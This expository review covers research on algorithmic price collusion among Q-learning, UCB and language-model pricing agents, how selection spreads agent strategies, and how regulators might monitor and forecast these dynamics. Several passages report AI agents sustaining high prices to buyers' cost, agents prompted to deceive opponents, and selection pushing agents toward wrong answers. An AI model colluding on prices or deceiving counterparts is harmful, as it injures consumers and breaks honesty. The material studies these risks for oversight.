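Outsiders know little about which pricing algorithms firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is little evidence that it is common in real pricing. Results for Q-learning are therefore better evidence that collusion can occur than that it is occurring now.

### Whether the choice has a collusive equilibrium

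Two studies of this question reach different answers, largely because they treat the cost of learning differently. Carissimo and colleagues make firms pay for it. In their game, two designers each set up a Q-learning program, which estimates the long-run profit Q(s, p) of charging price p in situation s. After earning a profit r and moving to situation s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, p) ← Q(s, p) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, p′) − Q(s, p)]

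The maximum is over the prices p′ the program could charge next. The designer chooses the learning rate α, the discount factor γ (how much future profits count), and the exploration rate ε (the chance of charging a random price). Ten values of each give 1,000 possible programs and a million pairs. The researchers ran every pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds. A designer's payoff was the average profit over all rounds, including those spent learning.

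They found a single equilibrium, with α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22. Prices at this equilibrium are erratic and only slightly above the competitive level.

The low discount factor helps explain why. In this market, prices are whole numbers from 0 to 6, production is free, the cheaper seller serves everyone, and demand is 6 minus the price. At the monopoly price of 3, two sellers share a profit of 9. A seller that cuts its price to 2 earns 8 instead of 4.5, a gain of 3.5. Even if its rival then kept it from ever earning anything again, the discounted loss at γ = 0.22 would be only 4.5 × 0.22/0.78, or about 1.3. Punishment can make this price cut unprofitable only if γ is at least 0.44.

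Carissimo and colleagues conclude that high prices require coordination among designers, which they call algorithm orchestration. But when they scored programs only on what the programs had learned by the end, the equilibrium discount factor rose to 0.99, a value at which future punishment counts heavily. They consider this scoring unrealistic because real firms lose money while their algorithms experiment.

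Luo and colleagues instead let firms train their algorithms at no cost before launch. After launch, every round counts and the rival is unfamiliar. For Q-learning, they trained 500 pairs of programs, producing 1,000 *policies*. A policy is a rule that sets a price for every pair of prices in the previous round. They rated each policy by its *value*, the sum of its profits, with profits k rounds ahead multiplied by 0.95^k, averaged over all starting prices.

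*Paired cooperativeness* is the value that a policy and its training partner each obtain when they play together. *Cooperative robustness* is the value that a policy and its best response each obtain, where the best response is the opponent that earns the most against that policy. If several opponents tie for best response, the measure uses the one that hurts the policy most. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both do well with a cooperative partner. Only tit-for-tat is robust, because its best response is to cooperate, whereas an opponent earns more against always-cooperate by defecting.

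The researchers used these measures to pick out three kinds of policy:

| Kind of policy | Value with its training partner | Value against its best response |
|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | bottom third | middle third |
| Colluding | top third | bottom third |
| Robust colluding | top third | top third |

A *meta-strategy* combines a kind of policy with a rule for updating it after launch. For example, "colluding, fast" picks a colluding policy at random and updates it at a learning rate of 0.5. Slower versions use a rate of 0.05 or 0.005. Q-learning had ten meta-strategies, including one random policy added for comparison.

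To build an empirical game, Luo and colleagues drew one policy for each meta-strategy and simulated every pairing, leaving out policies that had trained together. Each match lasted 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They repeated this for 40 sets of policies, with 100 starting points for each set, and solved the resulting games.

They also drew *best-response graphs*, which show which strategies a firm might switch to. To weight the arrow from strategy u to strategy v, they divided u's payoff against v by the highest payoff any strategy earns against v, then summed this ratio over all the games. The heaviest arrow into a strategy comes from the best reply to it. In the Q-learning graph, robust policies did better when they learned slowly, which preserved their robustness, while colluding policies did better when they learned fast, which let them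 stop an opponent from exploiting them.

The researchers repeated the exercise with two other types of algorithm. UCB (upper confidence bound) chooses the price with the best average profit so far, plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. The language-model agents ran on GPT-5 mini for 50 rounds, and their meta-strategies differed in the history of earlier play in their prompt and in whether it contained a strategic hint. When both firms had a unit cost of 1, every type of algorithm had collusive equilibria. The average payoffs, rounded to two decimals, imply roughly these collusion indices:

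| Algorithm | What both firms choose in equilibrium | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | colluding, fast | 50% |
| UCB | colluding, updating at half speed | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | hint to adapt, history of play against tit-for-tat | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | no hint, history of play against a robust Q-learning policy | 67% |

The figure for Q-learning covers the whole match, but the index had risen to about 70% by the end. A monitor's result can therefore depend heavily on the period it measures.

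In the Q-learning equilibrium, however, profit gives a seller almost no reason to choose a colluding fast learner over a robust slow one. To two decimals, the seller earns 0.28 against the first and 0.24 against the second, whichever it uses itself. A population could therefore drift from the first to the second, and its index would fall from about 50% to 17%. Some collusion still seems to persist when the equilibrium changes. When Luo and colleagues tested learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, robust policies replaced the colluding ones in the equilibrium and sustained an index of about 40%.

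Shorter matches and pessimistic starting estimates also moved the equilibrium towards robust policies and lowered collusion. When matches lasted 3,000 rounds, or about a month, robust slow learners made up 83% of the equilibrium mix.

The UCB result depends on which strategies are included. When the researchers added a Q-learning program that starts from random estimates, it made up 48% of the equilibrium mix, although it did badly against other Q-learners. Carissimo and colleagues' finding is similarly limited because their designers could not buy a policy already trained by someone else. A collusive equilibrium is therefore plausible where firms can train cheaply before launch or use a ready-made model, but doubtful where they must learn at their own expense.

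### How long it takes

In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined in detail how Q-learning works and saw no immediate reason to expect it to collude easily, according to the summary in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024). They also argued that firms might not choose Q-learning at all if a rival could exploit it while it learned. The programs of Calvano and his co-authors needed about a million rounds to learn, which would take 114 years at one price change an hour.

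Q-learning is slow because it treats prices as unrelated to each other. With 15 prices and two sellers, its table has 3,375 entries, and each round updates only one. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses neural networks to learn about similar prices at the same time and to experiment more where it is less certain. The algorithm could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds, or about six years if prices change every hour.

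This is a large improvement, but the collusion was neither strong nor reliable. Over 100 runs, the index averaged about 30%, while charging prices at random would give 40%. Frick therefore forced one seller to undercut for a single round to see whether it would gain. It did not gain in 36% of these tests, and in the rest the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent. But the share of unprofitable cuts had been 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, so this test, like the index, does not prove collusion on its own. The best evidence is the combination of high prices and a rival that punishes cuts and then returns to high prices, which Frick found in the runs that passed the test.

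Training in a simulator avoids the wait, and so does using a general-purpose language model. Simulator training is less certain to produce collusion, because *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* describes work in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from the simulator to the market. Language models need no pricing practice, and in Lee's experiment most of the markets that settled did so within 30 rounds, which is little more than a day if prices change hourly.

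The objection about slow learning therefore mostly doesn't apply to language models. Firms may still take much longer to adopt the algorithms than the algorithms take to raise prices, and in the German petrol market margins took a couple of years to rise. A regulator may have more time to act during adoption than after it.

### Differences between firms

Unequal costs are a serious obstacle to collusion. When Luo and colleagues gave one Q-learning firm a unit cost of 1 and the other 0.8, the low-cost firm chose policies that colluded less, since it could gain more by undercutting. The high-cost firm mostly chose robust policies to protect itself. In the most common pairing, the index was roughly a quarter, and most of the gain went to the low-cost firm.

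Calvano and his co-authors had found a collusion index of 76% even when one firm's costs were twice the other's, but they gave both firms the same settings. Collusion fell when each firm could choose its own. Lower costs may explain part of the fall, because when both firms had a cost of 0.8, the index was only about 29% in the equilibrium where they made the same choice. The researchers tested unequal costs only for Q-learning, so the result may not carry over to language models.

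Differences in the algorithms themselves can also prevent collusion. In one experiment that *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reviews, a deep-learning program exploited a slower Q-learner instead of colluding with it. Lee's mixed markets show that this is not a general rule:

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of the same models' single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
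| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Two firms used each model in the first six markets, and one firm used each in the last. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and markets that paired it with one other model were more collusive than expected. None of the differences in the table remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, a regulator should not assume that competition between AI companies will keep prices low for people who buy from the firms using their models.

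Choosing algorithms by profit can undo collusion as well as spread it. Within these markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices, but its rivals charged slightly less and took more of the sales. If firms copied their most profitable rival, a market split between Gemini and DeepSeek would become all DeepSeek, and its index would fall from 73% to 24%.

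Lee's results cannot show which single-model markets are equilibria, because the experiment included no markets where three firms used one model and the fourth used another. Those markets are needed to measure what one firm would earn by switching while the other three kept their model. Running all 12 such combinations at the same scale would take 192,000 calls to inexpensive models, slightly more than the original experiment took.

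### Speculators and bidders

Collusion between trading algorithms can also harm other investors. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that speculators whose trading algorithms use Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, raised the same concern. A monitor that checked only for high prices would miss this kind of collusion, because speculators can profit from falling prices as well as rising ones. To detect it, a monitor would have to compare the speculators' profits with what they would earn if they competed.

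In auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, collusion hurts the seller, and the warning sign is low bids. Fish and colleagues found that language models behave similarly in these auctions. These results support the claim that algorithms can collude outside retail markets. An empirical game could help to show whether traders and bidders would keep choosing such algorithms.

### What a regulator could learn before prices rise

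A regulator could run these experiments while most firms still set prices in other ways, simulating the commercially available algorithms against each other at realistic costs. If no collusive equilibrium appeared under any plausible assumptions, the regulator could give the market a lower priority. If one did, the regulator could use the payoffs to estimate how many firms would have to adopt the algorithm before it began to spread.

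The language-model results of Luo and colleagues illustrate this. One of their agents, the collusive one, has a history of play against a robust Q-learning policy. Another, the competitive one, has no history and mostly charges the competitive price. Where every seller uses the collusive agent, one that switched to the competitive agent would earn 0.24 instead of 0.30. Where every seller uses the competitive agent, either agent would earn 0.23, rounded to two decimals. If the collusive agent earns 0.01 less there, the threshold for its spread is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.06), or 14% of sellers. If it earns no less, there is no threshold, and even a few adopters could start the spread. The experiment ran each pairing only 40 times, too few to distinguish these cases. But the regulator would know to measure the collusive agent's payoff against competitive agents more precisely, and to watch the share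 of sellers using the collusive agent.

Both agents in this comparison use the same model, and neither has a strategic hint, so a regulator that tested only the model as sold would have seen competitive prices. Regulators should test agents with the kind of market history they will have in use, and ask whether algorithms from one vendor trained together. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, policies that had trained as a pair reached an index above 80% with little or no further learning.

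Price data alone would give a later and less reliable warning. Carissimo and colleagues propose a test based on the pattern of two sellers' prices. Erratic, similar and low prices are consistent with designers who compete, while steady prices suggest that designers coordinated. This may work for Q-learning programs, but Claude agents in Lee's experiment soon settled on steady prices although nobody had tuned them to work together. The test would wrongly indicate that firms using such agents had coordinated. It also can't be applied until the algorithms are already setting prices.

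## Where selection takes a population of AI agents

An empirical game shows whether a firm would gain by switching algorithms. The mix then changes according to how people choose their agents, a process biologists call selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for selection: the members of a population differ, copies resemble their originals, and some members get copied more than others.

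Software agents can easily meet the three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and differential success. They differ in model, instructions and tools, and a copied prompt works much like the original. Users and firms keep and copy the agents that do well and drop the rest, and providers retrain their models on behaviour that got good results. In standard models of selection, agents change one at a time, so these models fit copying by users and firms better than retraining, which changes every copy of an AI model at once.

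### Imitation and reproduction in finite populations

Replicator dynamics assume a population so large that chance has no effect. Two other models track a finite number of agents, and chance determines individual steps.

In *pairwise imitation*, the model draws two agents at random, and the first compares its payoff with the second's. It copies the second agent's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(second's payoff − first's payoff)))

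This is the *Fermi rule*, the copying rule in α-Rank with β instead of α for the selection strength. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used it to cover the range from pure chance (β = 0) to strict imitation (very high β).

In the price-matching market with 80% matchers, a matcher earns 3.2 and an undercutter 2.8. At β = 1, an undercutter that compares itself with a matcher copies it with probability 0.60, and a matcher that compares itself with an undercutter copies it with probability 0.40. Each kind of comparison makes up 16% of random draws, so the number of matchers rises by one in 9.6% of draws and falls by one in 6.4%. In a market of 100 sellers, each seller reconsiders once on average over 100 draws, and the share of matchers rises by about three percentage points.

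The *Moran process* models selection as reproduction. At each step, it copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. This fits cases where firms use their profits to run more agents. An agent's fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the selection strength, between 0 and 1. When w = 1 and 80% of agents are matchers, the number of matchers rises in 16.4% of steps and falls in 14.4%. The matchers' advantage is smaller than under imitation because the Moran process depends on the ratio of the payoffs, while the Fermi rule depends on their difference.

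A selection strength therefore means little without the units of the payoffs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that under the Fermi rule, multiplying all payoffs by a factor multiplies the selection strength by the same factor. Recording profits in cents instead of dollars would turn a strength of 1 into 100. In replicator dynamics, the same change affects only how fast the mix of strategies evolves.

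*Mutation* is an occasional random change of strategy, such as a user trying a new assistant. Without it, both models end with every agent using the same strategy, because agents can't copy a strategy that has disappeared. With mutation, the mix keeps fluctuating around an attractor and can occasionally jump to another.

For a very large population, Traulsen and colleagues show that imitation between two strategies follows

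dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(matcher's payoff − undercutter's payoff)/2)

When β times the payoff difference is small, the Fermi rule gives nearly the replicator equation, running at β/2 times the speed. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) notes that the Fermi rule does not otherwise reproduce the replicator equation. When β is large, only the sign of the payoff difference matters. With two strategy types, both equations have the same threshold of two thirds matchers. With three or more, they can follow different paths, so a market that starts near a boundary may end up in a different place under each equation.

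In a small population, luck can also carry the mix across the threshold. The chance that matching takes over generalises α-Rank's fixation probability to a payoff difference that changes with the mix. Let rⱼ be e^(−βd), where d is how much more a matcher earns than an undercutter when j sellers match. With k matchers among N sellers, the chance is

(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … , k terms) / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … , N terms)

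For 50 sellers, this gives:

| Matchers at the start | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 42% | 16% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 35 of 50 | 59% | 60% | 79% | 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 76% | 93% | almost 100% | 100% |

A monitor that relied on replicator dynamics would predict high prices with certainty at 35 matchers, but at β = 1 the chance is only 60%. With 700 matchers among 1,000 sellers, the chance is 96%. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show that such stochastic processes approach the replicator equation as the population grows. The equation is a reasonable approximation for a large market, but a poor one for a small market near a threshold.

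### Nine thousand strategies and 512 users

The largest test of imitation among language-model strategies is by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They used three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods.** Each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all players.
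- **Collective risk.** Each player keeps one unit or contributes it. If at least half contribute, everyone receives two units.
- **Common pool.** Players harvest from a stock that regrows, and each takes either a moderate amount or twice as much. If everyone takes the larger amount in the first round, the stock is gone for good.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, using four synonyms for each attitude. Each model then turned its own descriptions into programs. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, for a total of 9,216 strategies.

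A program can be tested on situations that never arise in play, which a monitor of live agents cannot do. The researchers took a four-player game lasting seven rounds and ran each program on every possible history of how many opponents had cooperated, 5,461 in all. The resulting cooperation rates are the program's behavioural fingerprint. Averaged over all histories, collective and selfish strategies cooperated at these rates:

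| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% and 8% | 79% and 19% | 51% and 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% and 14% | 70% and 22% | 33% and 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% and 9% | 91% and 24% | 67% and 15% |

These averages mostly measure behaviour in the last round, because three quarters of the histories lead up to it. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' selfish strategies in every round but the last, but little of this shows in the average. The fingerprints also show that a user's wording can have unintended effects. For all three models in the common pool game, prompts with the word "collective" produced strategies that were closer to the selfish strategies than to those produced by prompts with its three synonyms.

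Next, the researchers mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4 to 256. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies did well even when all were selfish, while welfare among Claude's and GPT's strategies collapsed once the collective share fell to around 40%. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies managed the stock well in groups of 4, but groups of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare even when all the strategies were collective.

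In the imitation experiment, 512 simulated users each chose a model and an attitude. In every generation, they played four games in random groups, compared their total payoff with that of one random user, and used the Fermi rule at strength 1 to decide whether to copy that user. A user who switched drew a new strategy from the matching set. Each user also had a 0.25% chance of changing model at random and a separate 0.25% chance of changing attitude. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the last 100 generations. Welfare efficiency is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

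| Game and group size | Efficiency at strength 0.25 | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Collective users at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71% | 65% | 49% | 40% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 67% | 57% | 56% | 18% |
| Common pool, 4 | 83% | 91% | 94% | 56% |
| Public goods, 64 | 19% | 4% | 1% | 11% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26% | 23% | 24% | 9% |
| Common pool, 64 | 24% | 15% | 8% | 19% |

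Large groups did much worse in every game and at every selection strength. Their 23% efficiency in the collective-risk game is about what a group of 64 gets when nobody contributes. That outcome scores 24% rather than 0% because the total is lowest when 31 players contribute and just miss the threshold.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some happen to consist entirely of collective users, who then do very well and get copied. But when users played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which averages out luck in the groupings, the results barely changed. The payoffs offer a simpler explanation, at least for the public goods game. A player who contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of 4 but only 3% of it in a group of 64, so the player's net loss is almost twice as large in the larger group.

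The proportion of selfish users is a poor measure of harm. The population with the highest efficiency in the table, 94%, had only 12% collective users. Gemini's selfish strategies made up 87% of it, and they share a stock well in small groups. A monitor that counted selfish prompts would have wrongly flagged this population.

The selection strengths are also weaker than they look. Payoffs in this experiment are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so at strength 1 even the largest possible gap makes a user copy the better strategy only 73% of the time. Profits in the price-matching market range from 0 to 4, so strength 1 there corresponds to strength 4 here. Over 2,000 generations, though, even a weak bias is enough to spread a strategy. At strength 1, a steady payoff gap of 0.1 takes a strategy from 10% to 90% of users in about 88 generations.

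Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it shows where imitation leads, but not how soon a real population would get there. They assume that users can see what others earn, have no brand loyalty and can switch freely. Real users would probably switch more slowly, and some might never switch.

### Large groups and large populations

Group size and population size are easy to confuse, and they can have opposite effects. Willis and colleagues varied group size in a fixed population of 512, while *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied population size with groups fixed at six.

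The game has six players, who start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. The players were copies of five commercial models. The researchers estimated payoffs from games between every pair of models, then calculated which model would be favoured by imitation at strength 1.

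When the population is a single group of six, imitation favours Qwen3-235B, which contributes the least relative to its partners. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less earns more than the others, even if the group misses its target. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which often left the pool just short of the target. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the mix that imitation favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random.

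In a population of 30 that forms random groups, imitation at moderate and high risk instead favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributes exactly its fair share. Agents now compare themselves with members of other groups, so a group's failure no longer cancels out of the comparison. The winner changes once the population reaches seven or eight. This change disappears when selection is weak or some of the competing models are removed, and at low risk Qwen wins in both populations. Even so, a platform that ranks agents only against others in the same group may be selecting for agents that make their groups more likely to fail.

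### Why cooperation survives in some experiments

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found a much more hopeful result with a Moran process. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in response to three styles of prompt. Populations of 12 agents then evolved until one attitude took over, with 500 runs for each starting mix. From equal numbers, cooperation won more often than either alternative in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggression won 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

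Both experiments used GPT-5.4 Mini. Its selfish strategies made up 65% of users in the large public goods groups and 80% in the large collective-risk groups, but in the Moran process its aggressive strategies won only 2% to 12% of runs from an equal start. Since the model was the same, the difference must come largely from the game and the way strategies were written and spread.

Memory and the number of players probably matter most. In Zúñiga Bolívar's games, each agent faced a single opponent for 1,000 rounds and could punish it for defecting. With the standard prompt, GPT's strategies earned these average payoffs per round:

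| | Against an aggressive agent | Against a cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| An aggressive agent earns | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| A cooperative agent earns | 1.07 | 3.00 |

The cooperative agent does better against both opponents, so choosing between whole strategies is no longer a dilemma. In Willis and colleagues' games, players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. A player who punishes a free-rider by withholding its own contribution also hurts everyone else.

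The starting mix also helped cooperation. Most neutral strategies cooperated almost as readily as the cooperative ones, so an equal mix was in effect two-thirds cooperative. Cooperation was less secure when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, especially when the simulation also reversed 10% of moves at random. Such errors make a cooperative agent look like a defector and can set off rounds of retaliation. From this start, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies, written with the standard prompt, won 12% of runs without errors and 60% with them. With the same start and errors, aggressive strategies won 52% to 77% of runs across all 12 combinations, not far from the 67% expected by chance.

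In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents built on Kimi K2 submit programs that could inspect the opponent's program before each move. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped. They measured each type's average payoff against the others and applied replicator dynamics.

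Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also tested the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and a player loses two points when the other takes their coin. Every starting mix in that game led to agents that only maximised their score. They suggest that reciprocity is simple to program in the prisoner's dilemma but hard in the Coin Game. Access to code may have mattered less than it seems, because the programs used it much less after the first of ten rounds of rewriting. With only ten runs per pairing, small errors in the payoffs could also move the boundary between starting mixes that lead to cooperation and those that lead to deception.

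Pilgrim and colleagues ran an experiment with no strategic interaction. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the same arithmetic problem. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using rewritten copies of the five most profitable survivors' prompts.

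Accuracy in this market fell from 37% to 10% and the average number of tokens from 309 to 160, although nobody had asked for wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate but went bankrupt, and the surviving prompts were instructions to be silent and quick. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned this change. A second market charged nothing for tokens but fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy there rose to 94%.

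Rewriting prompts could have changed behaviour even without selection, so a control version removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%, though the rise was not statistically significant over ten runs. The fall to 10% therefore came from selection. That fall may not have finished, since an agent that writes 160 tokens still loses 60 units per round.

This experiment had no cooperative outcome to find because an agent's income did not depend on what the others did. The population therefore had no threshold to cross and no second attractor, and the direction of selection depended entirely on what the market charged for. A monitor of such a market should compare what the market pays for with what buyers need, and read the prompts that survive. A table of payoffs between strategies would be of little use.

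### What a map of attractors gives a monitor

An attractor map shows where each starting mix leads. With more than a few strategy types, analysts usually build it by simulation. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations and counted how many reached each outcome. In the price-matching market, about a third of random starts would lead to a population of only matchers. That fraction measures the size of the basin of attraction, not the probability of high prices. To estimate that probability, a monitor should draw starting points from the strategy shares consistent with its measurements and count how many runs end in the harmful state.

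Such a map is most useful for showing which direction is dangerous. In the price-matching market, a rise in matchers from 55% to 65% deserves more attention than a rise from 85% to 95%, because the first rise brings the market close to a threshold it has not yet crossed. The map can also show when an intervention has to be large. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, let 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 choose among 16 positions. One position paid the most in the market, and another carried a bonus for doing what an overseer wanted. Theory predicted that the agents would respond gradually to changes in the bonus.

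In all 72 runs, the agents instead bunched together. When the bonus exceeded the best market payoff, all of them took the overseer's position. When the two were similar, runs with identical settings ended differently. The agents knew the payoffs and chose without copying others, so the result does not depend on imitation. A regulator that raised a fine slightly and saw no response should therefore not conclude that fines don't work. When the incentive is close to the best market payoff, it should not expect anyone to predict the outcome of a single market.

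Selection models are a poor guide to how existing agents will react when conditions change. In the model used by *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), higher stakes help unconditional defectors spread. But across the five language models tested, the share of play classified as unconditional defection fell as stakes rose. These results are compatible because the selection model describes which strategies get copied and the tests show how fixed models behave, so a monitor needs to measure both.

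An attractor map doesn't show how long a population takes to reach an attractor. Under the imitation equation with β = 1, the share of matchers in the price-matching market rises from 80% to 90% in the time it takes each seller to reconsider about three times. That is about three days if sellers reconsider daily and nine months if they reconsider quarterly. If the users simulated by Willis and colleagues reconsidered once a month, the simulation's 2,000 generations would last about 167 years.

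## Forecasting strategy shares from past data

Replicator dynamics and the Fermi rule each assume a particular way that agents change strategy. A monitor can instead try to learn the rule from a record of past shares.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of rule. Suppose the share of matchers in the price-matching market rises from 70% to 75% in ten weeks, and the monitor wants to know when it will reach 90%. Extending the rise in a straight line gives another 30 weeks. Replicator dynamics, with their speed fitted to the observed rise, give 16 weeks, because matchers' earnings lead over undercutters grows as matchers become more common. If sellers instead copy whoever earns more, however small the difference, the forecast is 44 weeks.

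All three forecasts fit the same two measurements, and a third measurement would hardly help to distinguish them. The forecast share for week five is 72.0% under replicator dynamics and 72.6% under strict imitation, a difference smaller than the 2.2-point standard error of an estimate from 400 sellers.

### Fitting a rule to five observations

Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023), in *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, developed a method for very short records. Their method, SIAR (side-information assisted regression), assumes that the rate at which each share changes is a polynomial in the current shares. It looks for the polynomial that best matches the observed rates of change at about five points on a single path, but considers only those that satisfy constraints known in advance. The tests relied mainly on two constraints:

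- Shares must stay between zero and one.
- Agents must not move towards strategies that currently earn them less.

In the price-matching market, these constraints can replace most of the data. A general cubic for p(x), the rate of change of the matchers' share, has four unknown coefficients. Matchers earn 3x − 2 more than undercutters, so p cannot be positive below two thirds or negative above it, and must be zero at two thirds. At x = 0 undercutting pays better, so p cannot be positive there. It cannot be negative either, because a share of zero cannot fall. So p(0) is zero, and the same argument makes p(1) zero. A cubic that is zero at 0, 2/3 and 1 has the form

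p(x) = k x(1 − x)(3x − 2)

This is the replicator equation running at speed k, so the monitor has to estimate one number instead of four.

The constraint on agents' direction has to hold at every possible mix, and a computer cannot check infinitely many mixes one by one. SIAR therefore looks for polynomials that come with a proof. Here the constraint requires that p(x)(3x − 2) is never negative, and

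p(x)(3x − 2) = k x(1 − x)(3x − 2)²

makes this obvious when k is positive, since neither share can be negative and the last factor is a square. Sum-of-squares optimisation is an efficient way to search for polynomials with proofs of this kind.

Sakos and colleagues first tested SIAR on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Under replicator dynamics, the players' choices cycle. SIAR used five points from the first 0.8 time units and predicted the path almost perfectly up to time 10. SINDy, a standard method that doesn't use the game's constraints, was accurate only near the data. When the researchers added noise, SIAR recovered the cycle well only when it used both constraints.

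Another test was whether SIAR could predict which of many equilibria the players would reach. Two to ten players each chose one of two routes and preferred the less crowded one. With ten players, this game has 252 equilibria. The researchers fitted SIAR to five points spanning a quarter of a time unit and checked its predictions at time 200. It predicted the right equilibrium from at least 96.1% of random starting points in every version of the test, and from nearly all of them in most versions.

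These are impressive results for five observations, but the data came from simulations and SIAR was given the payoffs. Sakos and colleagues suggest that an analyst could learn payoffs by questioning the players. Competing firms are unlikely to answer honestly, so a monitor would have to use simulated payoffs, and any errors in them would be built into the model's constraints. Suppose two undercutters actually earn 1 each, but the monitor believes they earn 2. A market with 60% matchers is then moving towards high prices, but the constraint only lets the model move towards low ones. The best fit is k = 0, which forecasts no change. If the constrained model fits much worse than an unconstrained curve, the monitor should suspect that its payoffs are wrong.

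Sampling error is just as serious. When 70% of sellers are matchers, their share rises by about 0.4 percentage points in 0.2 time units, the interval between observations in the matching pennies test, but the difference between two samples of 400 sellers has a standard error of 3.2 points. A platform that can classify all its agents avoids this problem, but an outsider working from samples has to wait much longer between observations.

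The form of the polynomial also matters. Strict imitation satisfies both constraints, but its rate of change jumps at the threshold, which no cubic can reproduce. A monitor that fitted a cubic to such a market would forecast that matchers would reach 90% in 16 weeks instead of 44. Sakos and colleagues proved that, for any chosen period and margin of error, some polynomial is accurate enough, but an analyst cannot use the proof to choose the degree.

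### Forecasting the effect of a new rule

A model can fit past shares well and still fail when the rules change, because it has learned how the population moved under the old incentives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics*, separate the incentive to change strategy from the cost of changing. In their model, the population moves in the direction z that maximises

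u(x)·z − ½ zᵀG(x)z

Here z lists the rates of change of the shares, which sum to zero, and u(x) lists the strategies' payoffs at the current mix. The first term is the gain from moving towards strategies with higher payoffs. The second is a penalty for moving, which reflects anything that slows agents down, such as having to learn new skills. The matrix G(x) sets this penalty. It can vary with the mix but not with the payoffs, so an analyst can learn it under old rules and combine it with the payoffs under new ones.

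With two strategies, the gain is z times the payoff difference and the cost is ½g(x)z², where g(x) is a single number. The best z is then

dx/dt = (matcher's payoff − undercutter's payoff) / g(x)

Replicator dynamics are the case in which g(x) = 1/(x(1 − x)), so changing is most costly when one strategy is rare.

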